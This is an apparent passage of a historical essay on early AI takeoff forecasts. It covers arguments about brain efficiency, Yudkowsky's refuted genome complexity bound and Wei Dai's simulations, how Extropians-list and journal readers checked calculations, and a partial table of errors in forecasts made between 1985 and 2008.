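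He concluded that takeoff should be slower if the brain is already near the limit of efficiency, because little hardware progress would remain once computers matched it. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than it could be, computers that matched it would still have twenty years of hardware progress ahead of them at the usual pace, and a machine that improved itself might make that progress in much less time.

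Most of the technical dispute was about wires. Cannell modelled a wire as a chain of tiny tiles, each about as long as an electron's wavelength, with a minimum energy for passing a bit from one tile to the next, so the energy needed grows steadily with distance. A reader trained in physics objected that electrons in a metal behave like waves and can pass through a regular crystal without losing energy at every atom. Cannell replied that his model predicts a wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) to be 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, close to that of real cables, and that this could hardly be a coincidence.

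The match doesn't establish a minimum, because a sender need not charge the whole wire for every bit. Another reader gave the example of a network cable that carries 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, with 2 to 5 watts of electronics at each end. Dividing the power by the bits and the distance gives

(4 to 10 watts) ÷ (2 × 10^10 bits per second × 100 metres) = 2 to 5 × 10^-12 joules per bit per metre

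Charging a metre of wire with Cannell's capacitance to one volt takes 6.5 × 10^-11 joules, at least 13 times as much. In a long cable, many bits travel one behind another as pulses, and the sender supplies the energy for each pulse once, plus whatever the cable absorbs on the way. Short wires on a chip behave roughly as Cannell described, so his figures may be reasonable for chips of the present type, but they are not a law of physics.

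Few readers could judge an argument that drew on neuroscience, electronics and thermodynamics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by it but said he could not assess it himself, so in April 2023 he offered $250 to anyone who would check it. That July he split the money among several commenters for contributing new technical arguments, without ruling on who was right. Cannell and his critics continued to disagree.

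Cannell had also challenged the idea that faster parts give faster thought. By his estimate, a network the size of a brain needs about 1,000 graphics processors just to hold its connections. Those processors could run about 1,000 copies of the same mind, each at roughly human speed, but could not run one copy 1,000 times as fast. The bottleneck he identified is the time a machine spends moving data between memory and processor, which Merkle's ratio leaves out. This bottleneck applies to the chips of 2022, but a design that kept memory and computing together, as the brain does, would not have the same one.

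Even if Cannell was right about efficiency, a slow takeoff doesn't follow. He estimated that those 1,000 copies would use one megawatt, or a kilowatt each, which is 50 times what a brain uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each copy's electricity would cost about $900 a year, far less than a human researcher's salary. Critics compared the brain to a bird, which flies very efficiently. An airliner burns far more fuel but flies faster, and passengers willingly pay for the extra speed.

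## The argument that the design of a human fits in 25 megabytes

Someone could know how fast a machine must run to match a brain without knowing how complicated its program must be. Some writers looked for an answer in the human genome, which contains nearly all the design information a person starts with, apart from the machinery of the egg cell. They reasoned that if the genome is small, the recipe for a mind is short, and people might be able to write one. In 2007 Yudkowsky calculated that the meaningful part of the genome is at most 25 megabytes. His readers and his own simulation then showed that the calculation was wrong.

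### From the length of a genome to the length of a program

DNA is a chain of units called bases. There are four kinds, so each base holds 2 bits, and the 3 billion bases of the human genome hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In a talk in August 2010, Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million bytes, said that lossless compression would shrink it to 50 million, and assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain. He equated this with a million lines of code.

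The argument uses a wrong compression figure. Programs written for DNA save only about a fifth of the space when they compress it losslessly, so that the original can be restored exactly. Reaching 50 million bytes would require discarding sequence on the assumption that it does nothing.

Biologists had a more basic objection. *The genome is not a computer program*, a 2008 blog post, quotes a software developer who had also put the genome at 750 megabytes. The developer pointed out that if 97 per cent of DNA is junk, less than 23 megabytes is left, and found this implausible because Microsoft Word alone took up 12 megabytes. The post replies that adding up the bits in a stored sequence does not produce code that anyone could run to build an organism. A cell has to read the DNA, proteins have to fold and find one another, and a growing brain needs years of experience.

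This objection defeats the claim that a program of 25 million bytes would reproduce a human brain, because the program would also have to imitate the cell and its chemistry. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a short program could produce some kind of mind. The code that defines and trains a language model can take up less than a megabyte, excluding the software libraries it uses, while the trained network of GPT-3 contains 175 billion numbers. But a short program can still be very hard to find.

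One anchor in Cotra's Bio Anchors report used the genome differently, assuming that a trained network would need about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. GPT-3 already had more than 200 times that many.

### One bit of selection against one copying error

Yudkowsky published his calculation on Overcoming Bias on 4 November 2007, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007). He argues in four steps that billions of years of natural selection need not add up to more than human intelligence can match.

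1. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has narrowed eight possibilities down to one, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Yudkowsky put mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, the equivalent of four children and two survivors. This bit is for the whole gene pool, so all the genes under selection have to share it.
2. In a stable population, selection removes harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears with the first death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death. Either way there is "one mutation, one death", so a slightly useful base takes as much selection to maintain as a vital one.
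3. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10^8 per generation. A genome with 10^8 meaningful bases therefore picks up about one harmful mutation each generation, which uses up the one available bit of selection.
4. At 2 bits per base, 10^8 bases hold 2 × 10^8 bits, or 25 megabytes.

The argument implies that the other 97 per cent of the human genome must be junk. The arithmetic is correct, and the copying error rate is close to modern measurements of about 1.2 × 10^-8. The figure of one bit in the first step came from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, but the figure of 25 megabytes was Yudkowsky's own.

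Several readers thought Yudkowsky had overlooked selection before birth. *Maximal Meaningful DNA*, a blog post of 3 December 2007, points out that about a hundred million sperm compete for each egg. That is more than 26 further halvings, which would raise the bound to a few hundred megabytes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had a good reply, that researchers measure the rate of copying errors in offspring, so the rate already excludes mutations lost with failed sperm.

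*Maximal Meaningful DNA* also quotes a general version of the bound by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. For four children per couple, his formula gives only 12 megabytes because it counts one bit per base instead of two, a harmless error.

### Aaronson's objection and its withdrawal

Aaronson first objected that Yudkowsky had confused two senses of information. He imagined a programmer whose code changes mostly at random or as a mechanical result of earlier code, and who can choose the value of a bit at most K times. In one sense, the finished application contains only K bits of meaningful information, because the programmer chose only that many. The second sense counts every bit that does something, which might be far more than K and perhaps all of the code. Biologists use this second sense when they ask how much DNA is functional.

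Aaronson turned the difference into a mathematical problem in his blog post *Deoxyribononapproximability*. He asked how hard it is to estimate the smallest number of insertions, deletions, reversals and copyings that would produce a given DNA sequence from nothing.

He then reread Yudkowsky's post and apologised. He had thought the argument was about the total number of bits that selection had chosen since life began, but it was about how many bases selection can protect at once. He now thought it much stronger, and supported it with a small model. The model is a string of bits that should all be 0. At each step, selection corrects one wrong bit, and then two bits chosen at random flip. If a fraction *p* of the string is wrong, the flips add 2(1 − 2p) errors on average. This equals the one error corrected when p = ¼, so a quarter of the string stays wrong however long it is. The model assumes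 that selection makes a fixed number of repairs per step, and simulations later showed that this assumption was the weak point.

Aaronson also noted that a genome could protect far more than 10^8 bases if it corrected errors as computers do, by storing redundant data that reveals where errors have occurred. He doubted that real genomes do this, since changing a single base can sometimes cause severe disease. If evolution had never found this trick, he wrote, then either computers should have an easier time surpassing evolution than people think, or "25MB is enough for pretty much anything!" In a reply that is evidently Yudkowsky's, the writer mentions working in AI and calls this an "amazing and completely unrelated coincidence".

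Aaronson added that the argument was testable because it implied that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA, and he asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample.

### What sex does to the calculation

A commenter called Cyan brought up a paper by David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge. MacKay also wrote a textbook chapter called "Why have sex?". According to *Bayesian inference and natural selection*, the chapter uses information theory to explain why recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genes in their children, is a better way to spread useful mutations and clear out others.

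MacKay found that the limit depends on where the differences between organisms come from. If they come only from new mutations, the largest genome that selection can maintain is proportional to 1/m, where *m* is the mutation rate per base. This is Yudkowsky's result. If they also come from recombination, a population whose genomes are G bits long can gain about √G bits per generation, and the largest genome is proportional to 1/m². Cyan warned that MacKay had noted under the heading of the section on mutation rates that it needed checking.

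Wei Dai gave an example in which selection eliminates ten bad genes in one generation instead of one. Two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Two of their four children get 110 good genes, the other two get 90, and the two with 90 die. Ten is generous, because if each of 200 genes is good or bad at random, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of about 7, and the better half of the population averages about 6 more good genes than the population as a whole. Six is still far more than one, and the gain grows with the square root of the number of genes.

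Yudkowsky found this "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a short Python program to test it. Each simulated couple had four children with randomly shuffled genes, and the better half of all the children survived. With a mutation probability of 0.1 per base, his argument implied that selection could maintain 10 bits. In the simulation, selection maintained 20, and he wrote that he was not sure why.

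Dai rewrote the program in C++ to make it faster and ran it with 1,000 individuals, 1,000 bases and mutation probabilities (m) from 0.03 to 0.14. The number of bases that selection could maintain was proportional to 1/m², not 1/m. Dai first ran the program for 300 generations. When Yudkowsky asked whether it had settled down by then, Dai ran it for 5,000 and got much the same result. With a population of 100, selection maintained about a third fewer bases, but the number was still proportional to 1/m².

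Another commenter later compared three kinds of reproduction. In the last column, individuals of similar fitness mate with each other.

| Mutation probability per base | Yudkowsky's bound | Maintained without sex | With random mating | With similar mates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 25 to 26 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 12 to 13 | not reported | 66 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 27 | not reported | not reported |

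The original argument is nearly right for asexual reproduction. Half the offspring die, so an asexual lineage can keep its genome from degrading only if at least half its offspring have no new mutations. The largest genome size G at mutation rate m therefore satisfies (1 − m)^G = ½. This gives 6.6, 13.5 and 27.4 for the three rows, close to what the commenter found. At a mutation rate of 10^-8, the limit is 69 million bases, or 17 megabytes.

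With sex, the limit works differently. Suppose that genomes contain N harmful mutations on average. Shuffling makes this number vary by about √N from one individual to the next, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8√N. In a stable population this must equal the number of new mutations, mG:

0.8√N = mG, which gives N ≈ 1.6 m²G²

If a genome can tolerate errors in a fraction *f* of its bases, then N = fG, and the largest genome is 0.64f/m². Its size therefore varies with the inverse square of *m*, as Dai had found. In one of Dai's runs *m* was 0.005, so the formula predicts about 39 errors among the 1,000 bases. The simulation settled at 53.

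Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that each death removes only one mutation. Individuals that die tend to have more mutations than average, and in that run each death removed nine or ten. For a human genome with 3 billion meaningful bases, the same formula gives only about 1,400 harmful mutations. Dai concluded that this line of inquiry gave no reason to think most human DNA is junk.

The model does not show that the DNA is useful either, because it makes selection unrealistically effective. In the model, exactly the worse half die and each base is shuffled independently. In real populations, many deaths are bad luck, and children inherit DNA in long blocks. Dai estimated that if a species had 100 chromosomes that never exchanged pieces, selection could offset about ten mutations per generation. That is ten times Yudkowsky's limit, but far fewer than the model allows with free shuffling.

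### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky left the original text of the post in place but added a warning near the top that his simulation had not given the expected results. He reported Dai's finding in an addendum at the end. He asked readers to regard "only the math I tried to calculate myself" as having failed, and to cite instead the biologist George Williams's 1966 argument that most species reached a limit on their complexity long ago, and the Human Genome Project's finding that people have fewer than 25,000 genes.

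This division was fair because neither Williams nor the Genome Project had relied on his calculation. But the gene count is weaker evidence for a small genome than he thought. He wrote that if all 3 billion bases were meaningful, it was unclear why there were so few genes. A commenter called Wiseman replied that the body uses one protein, collagen, in skin, tendons and muscles, and needs further instructions for when and where to make it. The number of genes does not limit how much DNA these instructions take up.

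Yudkowsky took longer to accept an explanation than to post the warning. A year later, a reader complained that Yudkowsky was still underestimating the speed of evolution, and Yudkowsky replied that he had marked the problem as "pending". Dai thought that checking MacKay's equations would take a couple of hours at most. By then Yudkowsky accepted that one death can remove several mutations, but he still wanted to reconcile this with Worden. He eventually wrote a summary for the Less Wrong wiki, and the original post now directs readers to it. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he states that the mathematical argument failed and explains the inverse square.

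The bound therefore rested on a wrong model, which its author corrected after a reader supplied the theory and the author wrote the test.

### MacKay against Worden

Worden's limit had seemed to cover sexual species too, which is why Yudkowsky had told readers that sex made no difference. Dai read the 1995 paper and found that its argument about the shuffling of genes was what Worden called "a powerful plausibility argument" rather than a proof. MacKay had also pointed out that in Worden's model an animal's genes fix its chance of having children, whereas in his own the animals compete, so that chance depends on how an animal compares with the others. In a postscript to the 1995 paper, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) discusses MacKay's paper, restates the limit as typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, and notes that the original derivation allowed for sexual reproduction.

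The two also measured different things. Worden measured how tightly a population clusters around a few forms of a trait, while MacKay counted correct bits. A puzzle that Dai posted shows how much this can matter. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions and knows nothing about the subject. Bob has stolen the answers but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he tells her instead whether most of the answers are "true" or "false", and she gives that answer every time, she can expect about 54. (Dai's formula gives 55, because it uses the standard deviation where it should use the average deviation.)

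One bit has given Alice four more correct answers, but she doesn't know which ones. Each answer is 54 per cent reliable, and a hundred such answers together contain less than half a bit of information. Similarly, a population that starts with random genes can gain about √G correct bases while gaining less than one bit in the stricter sense.

Yudkowsky noticed that this doesn't explain how selection maintains a genome that is already mostly correct. In Dai's run with 53 errors, selection offset about 4.7 new mutations per genome in each generation. When a base is right 95 per cent of the time, undoing one mutation gains about 4 bits, by the same measure that gave Alice less than half a bit. Killing half the offspring therefore gains roughly 20 bits per generation, so under MacKay's assumptions the one-bit limit fails even in the stricter sense. Yudkowsky came to think the open question was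 whether conditions in nature are closer to Worden's assumptions or MacKay's.

### How much of the genome is functional?

Biologists now estimate the functional share of the genome by comparing species. Selection removes harmful mutations, so functional sequences change more slowly over millions of years than they would by chance. Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated in 2014 that selection preserves 8.2 per cent of the human genome. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammals, put the figure at 10.7 per cent or more. These shares come to about 250 and 330 million bases, or 60 and 80 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

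In 2012 the ENCODE project announced that 80 per cent of the human genome was functional, but it counted any DNA that showed biochemical activity, whether or not that activity benefits the organism. Comparing species can give too low a figure, because it can miss functions that evolved recently.

These estimates make humans the counterexample that Aaronson had asked for. The 25-megabyte figure was too low by a factor of two or three as an upper limit, but it was quite good as an estimate to the nearest factor of ten. Yudkowsky was also right that most human DNA does not need to have a particular sequence. His reasoning still holds for organisms that reproduce without sex. It also holds for mutations that kill any carrier, because such a mutation dies with its first carrier before shuffling can combine it with others.

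Biologists have since had much the same argument. In 2017 Dan Graur calculated how many children people would need to have to make up for those lost to harmful mutations, and concluded that at most 25 per cent of the genome can be functional. Benjamin Galeota-Sprung and colleagues replied in 2020 that such calculations compare everyone with a mutation-free person, who has never existed. When they compared people with the fittest individuals likely to occur in a real population, the number of children required was much lower, and the calculation no longer ruled out a large share of the genome being functional.

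Whether the genome's useful content is 25 megabytes or 80 makes little difference to forecasts about AI. Both figures are small by the standards of modern software, and both leave out the cell that has to carry out the genome's instructions.

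## How readers checked the numbers

Few estimates made before the genome bound had both a reader who knew the relevant theory and an author willing to test it. Before blogs, most checking happened on mailing lists, in a journal that printed comments alongside a paper, in one organised debate, and among friends who read drafts.

### Replies on the mailing list

In March 2001 subscribers to the Extropians list were arguing about whether our world might be a computer simulation. Four days earlier Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, had considered how people should behave if it is. At 11:19 on 18 March, Bradbury worked out how many human brains a Matrioshka brain, his star-sized computer, could simulate. He had heard that Gwen Jacobs, at a recent meeting on very fast computers, had put the cost of simulating one second of brain activity at a month's work for a machine running at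 10^15 operations per second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so each second of brain time would take

10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Bradbury's next paragraph, however, used 3 × 10^30.

Yudkowsky replied 54 minutes later that he couldn't see how a month at that speed led to 10^30. He had also noticed a problem with Bradbury's claim that one of Drexler's nanocomputers, a cubic centimetre of molecular rods, would run the simulation a billion times too slowly. Drexler credited such a machine with 10^21 operations per second, which would be nearly fast enough if the simulation needed as much computation as Bradbury had typed.

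At 15:38 Bradbury apologised. He had meant one nanosecond of brain time, a billionth of a second, which does lead to 10^30 operations per second. He joked that he belonged at Lockheed, whose mix-up of units had helped destroy a Mars probe in 1999. The slip was harmless because he had used the right number in the rest of his message.

Yudkowsky found the problem by comparing figures within one message, which required no knowledge of brains. He didn't comment on two smaller errors further down. Bradbury gave the Matrioshka brain 10^42 operations per second and said it could simulate almost a trillion people, or 126 times the human population. His figures give 330 billion people, about 55 times the population of 2001. He then moved the computer to a star with 50 times the Sun's mass and raised the total to half a billion times the human population. That total would require a star four million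 times as bright as the Sun, but stars of that mass are only several hundred thousand times as bright.

The figure attributed to Jacobs was far more doubtful than any of these calculations. Bradbury didn't believe it, and when Yudkowsky asked where it came from, he answered "Lord only knows" and promised to look into it. Bradbury's own earlier estimate had suggested that a whole Matrioshka brain could not simulate even one human brain, which means a simulation would take more than 10^42 operations per second. The two estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 300 billion, far more than the error Yudkowsky caught.

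Some corrections reached the list through private email. In May 2002 Bradbury estimated how many planets in the galaxy are like the Earth. Bradbury (2002) corrected the estimate the same day, after Cole Kitchen emailed him privately to say that he had miscalculated 1 per cent of a number. We know about the email only because Bradbury thanked Kitchen publicly. The correction raised the number of Earths from 240,000 to 2.4 million, and the number of inhabited planets older than ours from 60,000 to 600,000. Bradbury blamed the mistake on doing "advanced" mathematics at two in the morning. He also pointed out that the old numbers would still hold if only 0.1 per cent of the galaxy were habitable, which suggests that the 1 per cent was a rough guess.

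Readers on the list could also accept a number but question what it measured. In December 2002 Bradbury wrote that one of Drexler's nanocomputers has the capacity of 100,000 to a million human brains. Leitl replied that this was true of operations per second but not of the number of bits stored. He called this a nitpick that did not affect Bradbury's point, but thought people should remember it when arguing about how many minds would fit in a glass of water. He was confident that one person would fit in a glass but unsure whether one would fit in a sugar cube.

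Leitl was right to treat the brain's storage and speed separately, because estimates of storage varied even more. Another mailing-list post, *Information content of the brain*, compares a figure of 10^13 bits for the synapses of the cortex with one of 2 × 10^27 bits for the entire brain. Storing a million brains of 10^13 bits each in a cubic centimetre of diamond would require one bit per 18,000 atoms, which advanced nanotechnology might manage. At 2 × 10^27 bits, a single brain would need 11 litres of diamond even if every atom stored a bit. The writer called the gap "embarrassingly large" and doubted that such estimates had any value, but still used them in calculations.

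### Comments printed beside a paper

The Journal of Transhumanism published comments on Moravec's 1998 paper on a separate page, linked from the end of the paper. Seven people took part. The page groups their comments by author, with Moravec's answers in between, and has no editor's verdict on who was right.

The first comment, Sandberg's, is dated 10 March 1998, and Hanson's came eight days later. Bostrom announced the issue on 23 March, so both had read the paper before most subscribers to the list heard of it. Sandberg's comment reads like a referee's report, with advice about references and a list of small errors. Moravec calls him "the reviewer" in his reply. The journal may have printed a report it had commissioned to help decide whether to publish the paper.

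Hanson mainly complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, as a scholar should, and had written something more like a chapter of a popular book. Moravec cheerfully agreed that it was a popular chapter. He wrote that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them" and preferred to leave the fighting to people who enjoyed it. He still defended his argument vigorously, writing eight replies in about a month, most of them within a day of the comment. He answered everyone except the last contributor, who asked in March 1999 how to achieve virtual immortality.

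The commenters sometimes checked one another. Paul Hughes argued that Moravec had treated neurons as simple on/off switches and had ignored microtubules, the tiny tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. If microtubules helped the brain compute, Hughes wrote, Moravec's estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared the output of a whole retina with that of a computer program, rather than starting from neurons. His figure therefore already included any computing done inside the retina's cells, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Three weeks later, Wlodzislaw Duch added that microtubules occur in all complex cells, including those of single-celled animals, and that he knew of no evidence that they compute anything.

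Moravec's answer deals with microtubules if the retina is typical of the brain. The retina does more than detect edges and movement, so his exception turned out to matter, but nobody in the 1998 exchange asked what else the retina might do.

The comments seem to have had little or no effect on the paper. A surviving copy of Moravec's article carries the name of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which took over the journal in November 2004, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies. More than six years after Sandberg questioned the figure, this copy still gives the brain as 100,000 times as large as the retina. It also still describes learning as trimming away neurons, although Sandberg had pointed out that learning trims synapses, not whole neurons. He had also asked for a reference to recent work on quantum computing with magnetic resonance. The copy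 describes the technique without citing that work, so Moravec may have added the description in response, or he may have ignored the request.

Moravec did revise the text at some point, though apparently for other reasons. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the same passage lacks the comparison to the chess computer Deep Blue and has a shorter aside about the memory of plants. Both versions contain the ratio of 100,000 and the trimmed neurons. The journal's copy also swaps parts of two sentences about the retina's cells, producing nonsense that one careful reading would have caught. Moravec's website has them in the right order.

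### A debate about one author's idea

Hanson tried to organise checking on a larger scale. In the summer of 1998 he asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings about the singularity. The list includes the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Drexler, Moravec and Hanson himself. Thirteen people responded. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) then invited everyone on the Extropians list to join Vinge and the commenters for two weeks of open discussion in September, and promised that excerpts would appear in the Extropy Institute's online magazine.

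Hanson wanted to concentrate on one author because he thought earlier discussions had failed for lack of focus. He wrote that many people expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what it would be or why, so nobody examined any one view closely enough. After five days he reported that "success has been limited", because people preferred to discuss their own ideas of a singularity.

Yudkowsky was one of those people, and he defended the practice. He thought Vinge's idea was right but too abstract to check until someone turned it into a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. If Vinge would not defend the claims, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had never supported them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy, and that the singularity was a real event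 that Vinge had noticed, so what mattered was whether it would happen. Both had a point, because without a model there was no calculation to check, but if every participant supplied a different one, refuting one would not refute the others.

On 16 September Vinge reduced the original claim to two statements: that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. He didn't specify in either statement how fast things would change, but he ranked some scenarios by likelihood. A very sudden takeoff came first, followed by no singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software.

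Hanson gave up half an hour after forwarding this message to the list. He wrote "O.K. Uncle" and admitted he had been wrong to think Vinge had in mind an analysis specific enough to focus a discussion. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He compared Vinge to Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology and privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon it would come, but had not, to Hanson's knowledge, defended those opinions in public. Hanson's introduction to the published discussion leaves readers to judge whether the discussion succeeded.

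The most useful check of a number came two days after he gave up, when he turned from Vinge to Yudkowsky's series of doublings. Yudkowsky conceded a point within three hours. The day before, Yudkowsky had called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless it came from a computing researcher who could describe how engineers would reach each new level, but someone who had read only the essay would not have known this.

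That message from the 17th also led to a dispute about publication. Hanson had described Yudkowsky as the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that many others agreed, including Moravec and Drexler, and that the valid reasons could be understood only with technical knowledge. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no "coherent analysis in favor of explosive growth" that had been through editorial review.

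Yudkowsky answered Hanson's demand for a technical analysis but apparently not the point about editors. On 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, had announced a web essay of about 65 kilobytes, partly in response to comments by More and Hanson. The essay summarised a longer work on how to design an AI, and Yudkowsky told readers they could follow the essay if they took a few assertions on trust. He later wrote that posting the full work would bring the mailing list "to its knees". Anyone who wanted to check the argument therefore had to read a very long, self-published document about AI design, which did not contain the growth equations Hanson wanted.

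Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, answered Hanson's question directly three days later. He doubted that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's criteria for an expert who believed in a sudden singularity, and thought it quite possible that none of them knew of any informed disagreement. He was sure Drexler would be interested in a debate, but expected it would be hard to find a forum Drexler would accept. If McCluskey was right, there was no published analysis because hardly anyone could have written one.

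### Friends who read the draft

Authors could also ask for comments before publication. Bostrom thanks the people who commented on earlier versions of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and singles out Finney, Hanson, Carl Feynman, Sandberg and McCluskey. All five were also among the 34 people Hanson invited to discuss Vinge.

The finished paper still contained a firing rate at least a hundred times too high, and none of Bostrom's later postscripts revised it. Even Sandberg, the neuroscientist in the group, probably found nothing odd in the rate, since he used it in his own estimate for Moravec. Most people making these estimates in 1998 used a similarly high rate, and readers who share an author's assumption are unlikely to challenge it. The acknowledgments don't include each reader's comments, so someone may have questioned the rate without persuading Bostrom to change it. Such a comment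 could even have led to his warning that the result was an upper limit.

### The regular checkers

The same few names recur in the archives. This table lists the main public challenges to particular calculations and arguments between 1996 and 2002. It leaves out some of the shorter comments on Moravec's paper, and includes Kitchen's private correction because Bradbury made it public.

| Checker | What they challenged | Year | Fault they saw |
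|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Yudkowsky's series of doublings | 1996, 1998 | model |
| Hanson | Moravec's argument that hardware sets the pace of AI | 1998 | inference |
| Hanson | Vinge's claims about speed | 1998 | model |
| Hanson | Yudkowsky's warp-bubble computers | 1999 | inference |
| Finney | Hanson's case against Vinge | 1998 | inference |
| Finney | Moravec's growth equations | 1999 | model |
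| Leitl | Yudkowsky's series of doublings | 1996 | input |
| Leitl | Bradbury's brains per nanocomputer | 2002 | inference |
| Sandberg | Moravec's brain estimate | 1998 | input and model |
| Sullivan | Yudkowsky's series of doublings | 1998 | model |
| Dai | Bradbury's nested shells | 1999 | model |
| Yudkowsky | Bradbury's cost of simulating a brain | 2001 | slip |
| Kitchen | Bradbury's count of Earth-like planets | 2002 | slip |

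Hanson made five of these fourteen challenges, counting his two to the series separately, and no one else made more than two. He also organised the Vinge debate, took over as the journal's chief editor the next month and read Bostrom's draft. Without him, the growth arguments would probably have received little public examination in the 1990s. Sandberg appears only once, which understates his part, since he also read drafts.

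Finney had defended Vinge's timing against Hanson, but in Finney (1998) he also questioned the popular argument that we could not predict superhuman minds because they would be to us as we are to insects. He pointed out that butterflies avoid people without understanding them. By the same reasoning, we might be able to predict the parts of a superhuman mind's behaviour that matter to us.

Hanson and Finney mostly questioned models and inferences, which takes some practice in comparing an argument with outside evidence. Catching a slip took only attention. But very few people were left to check the checkers' own work, and neither Moravec nor anyone else in the commentary pointed out that Sandberg had reversed the direction of his correction.

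Participants also relied heavily on each other's expertise. Five days after the Vinge discussion ended, Yudkowsky (1998) concluded from it in *Professional intuitions* that two people from different professions who hold strong opinions can't change each other's minds. He didn't think any quantitative model of the subject was good, including his own. He wrote that the best way to learn what nanotechnology could do was to ask Drexler or go to work for a company in the field. He was too busy with AI to study molecular engineering, so he believed in it without arguing about it.

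Hanson replied that asking Drexler had obvious bias problems, and that it would be better to evaluate Drexler's arguments. He also denied that he disagreed because he failed to understand AI, and said he could match any credentials Yudkowsky had in AI, physics or nanotechnology. Sullivan had not read Drexler's work either. Most of the chemists he knew laughed at it. He stayed neutral because he thought Drexler might have some nice equations, but the chemists had experience with real reactions.

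Nobody in this exchange proposed to check any of Drexler's numbers. Two and a half years later, Bradbury and Yudkowsky both took Drexler's figure of 10^21 operations per second on trust and based their argument about brain simulation on it. The figure may well have been sound, since Drexler had derived it in a technical book.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about professions was too pessimistic, at least where there was a number to test. Dai, a cryptographer, used a worked example and a computer program to change Yudkowsky's mind about the genome bound, a question in biology. Yudkowsky's argument with Hanson could not be tested in a comparable way, because they disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson thought several kinds of growing intelligence were relevant, including people learning at school, companies improving their products and animals adapting to their environments. Yudkowsky assumed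 by default that no such analogy applied to a superhuman mind. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky then had no basis for any claim about its growth, including how fast it would be.

### Where later readers would find a correction

Authors could not edit messages after sending them to the Extropians list, so they had to send corrections separately. Bradbury wanted to begin the subject line of his March 2001 correction with "CORRECTION", but he kept the old subject line so that archives would sort the message into the right discussion. The list's mailbox was full and rejecting his mail, so he sent copies directly to the people he was answering. The correction reached the archive, but with a subject line that an ordinary reply might have, and the original message still gives the cost of simulating one second.

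Moravec's readers were better off because the paper linked to the comments. At least one later reader followed the link, and the resulting blog post, *humans prepare to meet your strange* (September 2003), praises Moravec's argument and says interested readers "should definitely read the commentary as well". But the link could not help people who found the figure of 10^14 operations per second elsewhere. In 2005, even Bostrom, who had announced the paper himself, was still using Moravec's figure as published.

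Hanson used his own website to publish the comments on Vinge, Vinge's response and fifteen of the list posts. About a third of those posts discuss how fast progress might be. Two others are jokes, one a history of the debate in the style of the King James Bible and the other a set of predictions made by flipping a coin. The selection includes Yudkowsky's concession about the series of doublings but omits Hanson's question about editorial review, Yudkowsky's refusal to write equations and McCluskey's answer. Readers had to search the list's archive to find out how the argument ended.

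The warning on the genome post was unusual in that every later reader would see it. Yudkowsky did not add one to the series of doublings when he reissued that essay in 2001.

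## How often the numbers were wrong

The table below covers twenty of the calculations described so far, all published between 1985 and 2008. Where a calculation had several faults, the row gives the one that changed the answer most, and the last three columns are about that fault. "No one" means that no public objection to the fault has turned up.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, tested Hanson's growth modes by imagining small changes to history and asking whether the pattern would have survived them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) report in *How We're Predicting AI* that the model clashed with many plausible views of how technology and society develop, while Moore's law seemed to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

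| Claim | Year | Error | Who spotted it | How long it took | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff: machine researchers multiply without limit by 2036 | 1985 | wrong input | no one | – | left standing |
| Merkle: the brain's energy allows 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second | 1989 | wrong model | no one | – | left standing |
| Merkle: a desktop nanocomputer equals a billion people or more | 1989 | wrong model | Donaldson, in part | not known | disputed |
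| Yudkowsky: computing speed becomes infinite in four years | 1996 | wrong model | Hanson | under three weeks | disputed |
| Moravec: the brain performs 10^14 instructions per second | 1998 | wrong input | Sandberg | before publication | disputed |
| Sandberg: Moravec's figure is 10 to 100 times too small | 1998 | slip | no one | – | left standing |
| Moravec: dates for AI under four funding plans | 1998 | slip | no one | – | left standing |
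| Moravec: a $1,000 computer matches the brain in the 2020s | 1998 | none | – | – | left standing |
| Bostrom: the brain performs 10^17 operations per second | 1998 | wrong input | Carlsmith | 22 years | corrected by others |
| Bostrom: supercomputers reach that speed between 2015 and 2024 | 1998 | none | – | – | left standing |
| Hanson: growth turns explosive around 2150 | 1998 | wrong inference | no one | – | left standing |
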